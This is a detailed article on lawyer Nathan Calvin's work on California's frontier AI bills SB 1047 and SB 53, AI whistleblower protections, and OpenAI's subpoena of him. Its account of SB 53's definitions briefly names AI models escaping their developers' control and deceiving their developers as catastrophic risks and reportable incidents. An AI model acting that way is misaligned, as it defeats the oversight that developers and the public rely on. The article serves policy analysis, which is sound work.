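# Nathan Calvin of Encode: California's frontier AI bills and the OpenAI subpoena

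## Calvin's career and his defence of SB 1047, 2024

Nathan Calvin is a lawyer who works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy, mainly in US state legislatures. He helped shape two California bills on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. In October 2025 Calvin said publicly that OpenAI had demanded his private communications about SB 53 through its lawsuit with Elon Musk. OpenAI disputed his account.

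Calvin has a law degree and a master's in public policy from Stanford, and he spent a year as a technology policy fellow at the US Senate Judiciary Committee, according to his Encode staff biography, *Nathan Calvin*. During the SB 1047 campaign he was senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. He then moved to Encode, an AI policy nonprofit formerly called Encode Justice, where he is general counsel and vice president of state affairs. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gave the same titles when it listed him as a speaker for April 2026.

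### From a statement of intent to a bill

A California bill has an author, who is a legislator, and often a sponsor, an outside organisation that wants the law and does much of the work on it. LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, describe that work from the lobbyist's side. The sponsor researches the problem, drafts language, finds a legislator to carry the bill, negotiates with opponents, prepares committee testimony and, after a veto, decides whether to try again. Sponsorship is common, and KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* put the number of sponsored bills in 2013–14 at 712, which is probably an undercount because disclosure is voluntary.

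Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. In September 2023 he introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what a law should do and invites comment but cannot advance at that point in the year. His office outlined the plan in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. AI laboratories would test their most advanced models for dangers, tell the state how they would respond to warning signs, and face liability for foreseeable harm. The state would also build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small firms.

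Wiener then looked for organisations to turn the outline into statute, Calvin told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on 19 August 2024. The CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action signed on as sponsors. Calvin said their job was to add technical detail to Wiener's general intentions, and that the senator was deeply involved in the drafting. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by Wiener's office when he introduced the full bill in February 2024, named all three sponsors.

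The bill changed substantially over the next six months. Calvin went through the amendments in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, an August 2024 podcast debate with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill then at the Mercatus Center. Legislators dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the penalty of perjury from companies' submissions. They also replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, which requires the precautions a sensible firm would take against foreseeable harm. The AI developer Anthropic had requested some of these changes. Another amendment set a minimum training cost, after critics pointed out that a threshold based only on computing operations would cover smaller and smaller firms as computing became cheaper.

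### What the final bill required

Both houses had passed the bill by 29 August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model trained from scratch was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Calvin said the largest training runs with public figures used about 10^25 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but not the $100 million threshold, which was adjusted only for inflation.

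The duties all depended on the definition of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other comparably serious harms also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere did not.

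Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol that described its tests for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, it had to assess the model, install safeguards and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The final text required developers to keep their test results and report the outcome of the assessment to the state's Attorney General. The summary 80,000 Hours gave its listeners described a stricter rule, under which developers would publish the results.

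The Attorney General could sue over violations. Civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and were capped at 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $150 million in computing costs, the caps would be $15 million and $45 million, not counting damages. In judging reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A whistleblower clause barred retaliation against workers who told the state about violations or grave dangers.

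### Who answers for a modified model

Open-weight models were the bill's hardest problem because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter them. For example, a developer might spend $150 million on such a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and release the weights. One firm might then spend $12 million on fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), while another might spend $2 million on removing its safeguards.

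People on both sides described a simple $10 million rule, under which the first firm would take over responsibility. The bill that the California Legislature passed also required the fine-tuning to use at least 3×10^25 operations. If 10^18 operations cost 40 cents or less, $12 million buys that much, and the first firm has made a new covered model and takes on the full set of duties. At the ratio implied by the bill's own main thresholds ($100 million for 10^26 operations, or a dollar per 10^18), $12 million buys only 1.2×10^25, and responsibility stays with the original developer.

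The $2 million firm would never have become a "developer" under the bill. Responsibility would have stayed with the company that released the weights. Its protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill expressly defined to include the removal of safeguards. However, the clause defining fine-tuned copies as "derivatives" mentioned only those costing more than $10 million, so a defendant could have argued that a $2 million fine-tune fell outside it. Neither Calvin nor Ball read the bill that way. The original developer would not have been liable automatically. A court would have asked whether it had taken reasonable care, for instance by testing how easily the safeguards could be removed. The $2 million firm would have remained answerable under other laws.

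### The objections

Some opponents said that only large companies could afford the required testing, so the bill would shut out startups and entrench the incumbents. Calvin answered that the bill applied only to firms that could spend $100 million on training a single model, and that those firms could pay for safety tests. He put the cost of compliance at a single-digit percentage of training cost, which for a model at the threshold means $1 million to $9 million. He based the percentage on conversations with people who knew the work, not on a published estimate. The charge that big AI companies had engineered the bill to protect themselves looked weaker once OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Calvin did accept that startups might suffer indirectly if the companies whose models they relied on stopped releasing them.

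CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill put California's position as a global hub at tremendous risk. Calvin thought the objection that companies would leave was not very serious, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. (The final text has no clause on territorial reach, so this reading depended on general law about state jurisdiction.) He acknowledged that companies had withheld products from Europe over regulation, and that some level of regulation could drive them out of California too. In the podcast debate, Ball guessed that Meta might bar Californians from using its next open model. Calvin pointed out that Meta would also have to move its headquarters, and Ball withdrew the suggestion.

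The best-known critic of the bill's effect on open-weight models was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports her argument that the shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models that someone else might switch off, and that academic research would suffer most. Calvin said this was simply false, and the bill's text supports him on the main point, since developers had to be able to shut down only training and the copies they controlled. However, operators of very large computing clusters also needed to be able to cut off customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, which could have included customers working on open models.

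Ball's argument about liability was a stronger part of the open-weight case than Li's argument about shutdown. He said Meta would be liable for the vast majority of modified versions of a future covered model, in uses it could not possibly foresee. Calvin asked him to suppose that Meta tests a later model, finds that it can easily attack critical infrastructure, adds a guardrail and publishes the weights, and that someone then removes the guardrail for very little money. Calvin did not think Meta could disclaim all responsibility for a result it had every reason to expect. He also argued that negligence law already imposed this duty and that the bill mostly brought it to executives' attention. Ball doubted that. He said courts have made it hard to sue software makers for negligence, so nobody knew how existing law would treat AI, and SB 1047 would have settled the question against developers.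 Ball seems to have had the better argument on this point, and if he was right, the bill was a bigger legal change than Calvin's word "modest" suggests.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected to SB 1047 on principle. Calvin, who said he respected Howard, summarised his view as being that open weights are a long list of numbers, and no government should stop anyone from publishing one. Calvin, who had once spent a summer at the American Civil Liberties Union, found such absolute principles appealing, but he would not extend this one to numbers that could shut down an electric grid. In Calvin's view, the bill affected open release only when a model cost over $100 million, testing showed it could cause a catastrophe, and the developer had no way to publish it safely.

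Critics called the threshold arbitrary. Calvin compared it to a speed limit, which is also arbitrary but works because drivers know what it is. A rule based on an overall judgement of danger would have left startups unsure whether they were covered. He agreed that some dangerous models would fall below the threshold.

He conceded more about cheap training, saying that if someone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, it would spread regardless of California's liability law. He called the bill a bet that danger would come from large, expensive systems and that training efficiency would improve by a single-digit multiple each year. If efficiency suddenly improved 10,000-fold, he said, the bill would not "do that much".

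Under his assumption, a fixed dollar threshold becomes less effective over time even in the gradual case. With a threefold gain each year, an ability that took $100 million to train in 2024 takes about $11 million in 2026 and a little over $1 million in 2028. With a ninefold gain, it reaches $10,000 in just over four years. These are training costs; the price of using a finished model had no bearing on the threshold. So the bill would have covered the first, most expensive models with a new ability, but not new models with the same ability some years later. The value of that interval depends on what governments and companies would have done with it.

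Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called SB 1047's requirements premature given the "underdeveloped science" of AI safety, Kohler reports. Ball wanted more evidence that AI was heading for a dramatic leap, and trusted Congress to act once models did something frightening. Calvin thought that by then it would be too late to act well. He gave the example of a new virus that might become a pandemic. Closing down society would be an overreaction, but starting on a vaccine would be sensible. He also argued that emergency legislation would resemble the Patriot Act, which a few national security officials would write in private, whereas SB 1047 had gone through months of public amendment. Ball agreed that such a law was the main risk of his own approach.

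Calvin was least convincing on China. Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others, had predicted that the bill would damage American competitiveness. He answered that some of the people most worried about China also wanted to publish the most powerful models, which China could then download. That is a good reply to Meta or an investor in open models, but not to a company that keeps its weights secret. He added that China regulates AI strictly at home and that American companies said they already did most of what the bill required. He conceded that beyond some level of regulation, a country would need assurance that others would follow.

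### Why a state should act

Calvin's replies rested on a general argument that SB 1047 would turn the companies' own promises into law. AI developers had made voluntary commitments on safety testing and cybersecurity at the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Calvin saw a collective action problem in which each company might prefer to be careful but also wanted to release first, and would break its promises under that pressure. He cited people who had left the laboratories and said the same. This argument is in some tension with his claim that compliance would be cheap because companies were already doing these things. The two are consistent only if current practice is good and likely to get worse, which is roughly what he believed.

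He also liked liability because it costs little if the fears prove wrong. A licensing regime slows everyone down whether or not models are dangerous, whereas a developer whose model causes no catastrophe pays no damages. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the bill had costs either way, and she was right, because the protocol, tests and audit applied to every covered model. Calvin then compared those costs to an insurance premium. Ball warned that an ambitious prosecutor could bring a novel case after a cyberattack in which an AI model played some unclear part, and that a single judge's ruling would then set the standard for the country. Calvin answered that negligence law has always worked like this.

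Calvin would have preferred a federal law, but he supported a California one because he did not expect Congress to act soon and thought states had more power than they realised. His example was Proposition 12, the California ballot measure that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, including pigs raised in other states. Pork producers sued, and the Supreme Court sided with California in a close decision. Calvin concluded that a state's leverage comes from the size of its market. He thought a company might give up Montana, but would change its product everywhere before giving up California, New York or Texas. He thought it mattered less that the AI companies were located in California, except for provisions such as whistleblower protection that depend on where employees work.

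The state's record lends this some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that California's rules on carbon emissions and digital privacy have long shaped national policy. But Ball objected to this influence. He said Texans had no vote in Sacramento and would not put up with it as their technology regulator. Calvin replied that Congress could override the state whenever it chose.

### The veto

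Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the sponsors' case, agreeing that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. But he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

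Newsom's point about small models was close to what Calvin had conceded in August, but Newsom drew the opposite conclusion from it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based largely on what anonymous supporters of the bill said, pointed out that nobody in the debate had wanted small models covered, since opponents had demanded their exclusion and the sponsors had gladly agreed. It also offered a kinder reading, that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. That position is coherent for paralegal software or medical advice, but it poorly fits the harms SB 1047 was about, because a terrorist who adapts a model to build a weapon will not follow California's rules on use.

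In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" and said that the campaign was just getting started. In August, Rodriguez had asked him whether the sponsors were using up scarce political capital on a bill that might soon look wrong. Calvin was unsure, but he thought political effort was more like a muscle, which strengthens with use. He said the campaign had found allies it had not known about, including the service workers' union SEIU, and would still have them next time if the bill failed. He admitted that the opposition had grown stronger too. He also mentioned that a Wiener bill on car break-ins, a far simpler matter, had needed at least three attempts.

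In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quoted, Ball urged the sponsors to try again in smaller pieces, and suggested audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements.

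## SB 53 and the protection of AI whistleblowers, 2025

Wiener's second attempt began with one of the smaller measures Ball had suggested. He introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and by March it protected employees who reported dangers at frontier AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project.

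This early version covered every employee of a company that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing. Employees could report a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. They could also report false statements by the company about how it managed such risks. The committee received no timely opposition.

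### The California report and the growth of the bill

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked three academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against the bill, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

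*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. Its "trust but verify" approach was that companies should publish information about their safety practices and testing, and outsiders should be able to check it. The report recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protection, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and legal thresholds that are easy to revise. It was closer to Calvin's position than to Ball's in their dispute about how long to wait for evidence, because it counted predictions and simulations as evidence alongside harms that had already happened.

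When the draft report appeared, Encode (2025) said it included key provisions of SB 1047, and Calvin called it "a great starting point" for more transparency and accountability. Encode's claim was fair with regard to audits and whistleblowers, but the report's eight principles contained no liability rule, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no shutdown requirement.

In July Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report serious incidents to the state. Encode (2025) quoted Calvin as "thrilled" to sponsor a bill that built on the group's work and put the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Putting those commitments into law had also been his main argument for SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the July text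 also included independent audits.

Amendments of 5 September removed the audits, which would have started only in 2030, along with much else that the industry disliked, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower provisions. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they used only internally.

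Encode's *Our values and priorities* explains why the organisation sponsored the bill. Encode bet that states could act faster than many people assumed, and that success in the companies' home state would encourage other states to follow. After the veto, it wanted a bill that could pass. It says it would not give up transparency about the risks of the most capable systems, whether a company had released them or was using them internally. Encode presents the loss of the audits as a compromise that it later made up for by lobbying to restore them in a similar Illinois bill.

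The final text only partly met Encode's condition. Large developers must publish a general account of how they manage the risks of internal use, but they send only confidential summaries of their risk assessments to the state. This leaves a gap because a company may use a model internally for months before the public learns of it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and linked the law to the report he had commissioned (Governor of California, 2025).

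### What the law requires

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large developers.

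A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, how it protects unreleased model weights, and whether it uses outside evaluators. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

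Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than basic product details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

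All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. An incident in which no one has been hurt counts only if a model deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

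The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers, even though smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties only for firms with over $500 million in revenue |
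| Safety plan | Published protocol, required before training | Published framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; state could sue over harm | No new duty of care |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | None; large firms disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut a model down | None |
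| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only, with the widest rights for risk staff |

The main loss in SB 53 was a standard set outside the company. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a company's precautions unreasonable even if the company had faithfully followed its own plan. SB 53 mostly holds a company to what it has written, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could violate. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim could still sue for negligence, but on the uncertain terms that Calvin and Ball had argued about in 2024.

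SB 53's penalties are easier to trigger, because a false statement or a missing report is enough. They are also small, since $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Business groups including CalChamber still called that amount excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

The same groups repeated Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small developers can build dangerous models too. The California report had also advised against thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. Newsom signed SB 53 even though it kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test. In response to the objection, the legislature required a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

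The law may have applied to very few companies at first. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, counted two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as a large one.

### Who can blow the whistle

California already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law, but an AI company could do something very dangerous without breaking any law. Calvin argued more generally that Californians deserved to know how the largest AI companies were handling serious risks. The bill's sponsors wrote in a joint letter, which the Senate committee quoted, that this depended on employees. Researchers and engineers would probably be the first to see a danger, but broad confidentiality agreements could stop them from telling anyone, including the government. The sponsors added that OpenAI, Anthropic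 and others already had internal reporting procedures, so that part of the bill would require little that was new.

The sponsors had a recent example from OpenAI. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

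SB 53 gives its widest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". If she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that SB 53 has been violated, she may report it. She can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her own superiors or another covered employee with power to investigate, and no contract may prevent her from doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses.

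Suppose a safety evaluator at a large developer finds that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen that could kill thousands, and her managers decide to release it anyway. She tells the Attorney General and loses her job. The company has broken no law, because its framework doesn't forbid the release and it hasn't lied about it. SB 53 still protects the evaluator, who is almost certainly a covered employee. In court she must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

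Suppose an engineer who works on the company's billing software sees the same test results and makes the same report. SB 53 probably does not cover him, because assessing catastrophic risk is not part of his job. California's general whistleblower statute does not protect him either, because the company has broken no law. The company could dismiss him for the report without violating either law.

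The engineer would be protected if his employer had promised in its framework not to release such a model without safeguards, because the release would then violate SB 53, and any employee can report a violation. He would also be protected if the company had misled the public about the danger. His protection therefore depends on how much the company has promised in writing, and he would need to know the framework well before deciding whether to speak.

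The definition of a covered employee may be wider than it looks. LawAI points out that the whistleblower chapter counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only a loss of property. A security engineer could therefore argue that she is covered because preventing such incidents is part of her job. Courts may have to settle this. Contractors have a weaker position, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

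The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the late amendments had disappointed several early supporters. It correctly stated that the amendments excluded most of the workforce. However, its comparison with other laws wrongly lists reports made before any harm as unprotected. The statute protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before harm occurs.

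Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the narrowing. He told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more people might use them unfairly, and that Encode took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. This defence is not very convincing, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and superiors, not to journalists, and exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests. Those limits deal with most of the risk to trade secrets, whoever makes the report.

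Even the evaluator might achieve little. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of frontier laboratory employees in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

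### The bill in Congress

A federal law could close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Workers could take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If they suffered retaliation, they could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill covers people who develop and deploy AI, not just risk staff, so the billing engineer would have a better chance of protection under it. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add court orders against retaliation, which SB 53 already provides.

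Encode endorsed the federal bill, according to a Senate announcement on Capitol Releases. The bill has support from both parties, but the Senate referred it to committee on the day Grassley introduced it and had taken no further action by June 2026. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before passing anything. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

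### Anthropic's two positions

Anthropic wrote to legislators in 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if they made certain changes. Many people took this for opposition. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the company had been neutral and deserved some credit for offering detailed proposals, though it still had the incentives of a large company. Legislators made a good fraction of the changes, and Calvin guessed that Anthropic might respond with something positive that fell short of full support. Two days after the interview, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse the bill.

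A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but could not wait for one. It also warned that without SB 53, competition might push laboratories to cut back safety and disclosure programmes. Calvin had made the same argument for SB 1047.

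Anthropic's endorsement also fits a less flattering remark Calvin made in 2024. He told 80,000 Hours that when companies say they want regulation, they often mean that the government should "mandate for the rest of the industry what I am doing now" and let them certify their own compliance. Anthropic wrote in its letter that SB 53 would formalise what it and many others already did, and by then the bill no longer required audits. SB 53 still went beyond self-certification, because the state could punish false statements and employees could report them, but it was much closer to what Calvin had described than SB 1047 had been.

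### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI took a different approach in a letter to Newsom on 12 August 2025, which warned of a "patchwork" of state rules. The letter did not name SB 53, which was then before the legislature. In its summary, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice. CAISI tests frontier models for the US government. OpenAI had already committed to working with CAISI and had signed the European code, so it would have qualified immediately.

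Calvin said this would have gutted the bill. He argued that it could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). OpenAI responded that it had sought harmonisation and had not opposed SB 53.

Calvin was right about the proposal's effect. An agreement with CAISI is voluntary and mainly lets the government test models. It does not oblige a company to publish a safety framework or report incidents to California. The European code goes further, but the letter proposed only that companies sign it, not that they follow it. According to CSIS, by mid-2026 CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under OpenAI's proposal, those agreements could have exempted nearly every American company that SB 53 was written for.

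OpenAI's statement that it did not oppose the bill is formally accurate, since the Assembly committee's September list names it as neither a supporter nor an opponent. But "harmonisation" is a generous word for what it asked for. The final law allows a much stricter form of harmonisation. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of California's, but only for incident reporting, and only if the standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A company that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The law gives the European code no such role, and no agreement or signature counts as compliance by itself.

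Calvin said little about the letter while the bill was pending because, he told Goldman, he had not wanted SB 53 to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. After Newsom signed it, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. OpenAI had by then subpoenaed Calvin for his private communications about SB 53, and he said Lehane's claim was deeply at odds with his experience.

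## The OpenAI subpoena and the dispute over it, 2025

The subpoena grew out of an older dispute about who should control OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit and later put its commercial work into a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to move the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against the financial interests of shareholders. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI more than $44 million, was already suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had broken promises to keep it a charity. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He asked the federal court in Oakland for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the restructuring until trial.

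### Encode's brief

Encode opposed the restructuring too. On 27 December 2024 it asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a filing in which a non-party offers the court arguments about a case. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring and did not address his antitrust claims. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI did not.

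The brief relied mainly on a difference between directors' legal duties. Directors of a charity must serve its charitable purpose, and OpenAI had described its own duty as one to humanity. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation only have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, and they owe no duty that the public could enforce. Encode said that two safeguards would be weakened. OpenAI's charter promised that the company would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The nonprofit's board could also cancel all equity if safety required it, a power Altman had mentioned in a 2022 text message. The brief concluded that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price, since OpenAI had told investors that money might mean little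 once AGI existed.

Calvin said in a press release from Encode (2024) that the public interest required OpenAI to keep its word. The release also included statements of support from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. OpenAI later defended the plan in a statement to Fortune (2025), saying that its nonprofit would remain and that Anthropic and xAI had the same corporate structure. This did not answer Encode's main point about what the new company's directors would owe the public.

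The brief stated that only Encode and its lawyers had contributed money intended to pay for it, and it did not list Encode's donors. Both sides later relied on this.

The court accepted Encode's brief but denied the injunction in March 2025. In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She wrote that if they had, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and she offered an early trial. Encode's argument was therefore relevant, but it could not decide the motion, which depended on what Musk and Altman had written to each other years before.

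Encode also joined two open letters about the restructuring, Not For Private Gain and one organised by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Midas Project's letter asked OpenAI to be more transparent about its plans and gathered more than 10,000 signatures.

### From the subpoenas to Calvin's thread

In February 2025, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. He approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing it (Rogelberg, 2025). In April, OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), which allowed it to seek evidence from other people about his actions.

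Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, the first addressed to Encode and the second to Calvin personally. SB 53 was still before the legislature, and OpenAI sent Newsom its letter about state AI rules the same month. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that he was so surprised he gave the deputy a fist bump and wished him a good night.

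The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September, describing requests for documents about Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin replied that no such documents existed. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Calvin said OpenAI seemed to have trouble believing that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue.

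Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 on 29 September to make his main complaint, because he did not want to distract from the bill. On 10 October he published a thread on X. *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post by thezvi that is critical of OpenAI, reproduces it. Calvin wrote that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53 and had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and had not been behind the bill. Encode had three full-time employees. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

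In the thread, Calvin objected to OpenAI's demand for his own messages. He conceded that if OpenAI had only sent Encode a subpoena about its funders and any contact with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". Most of the later argument left out this concession.

### The nine requests

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day and published the list of documents requested in the subpoena. He invited people to judge for themselves what the subpoena was really about.

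| Request | Documents sought | Limited to Musk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Any coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited to those named |
| 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, but limited to those named |
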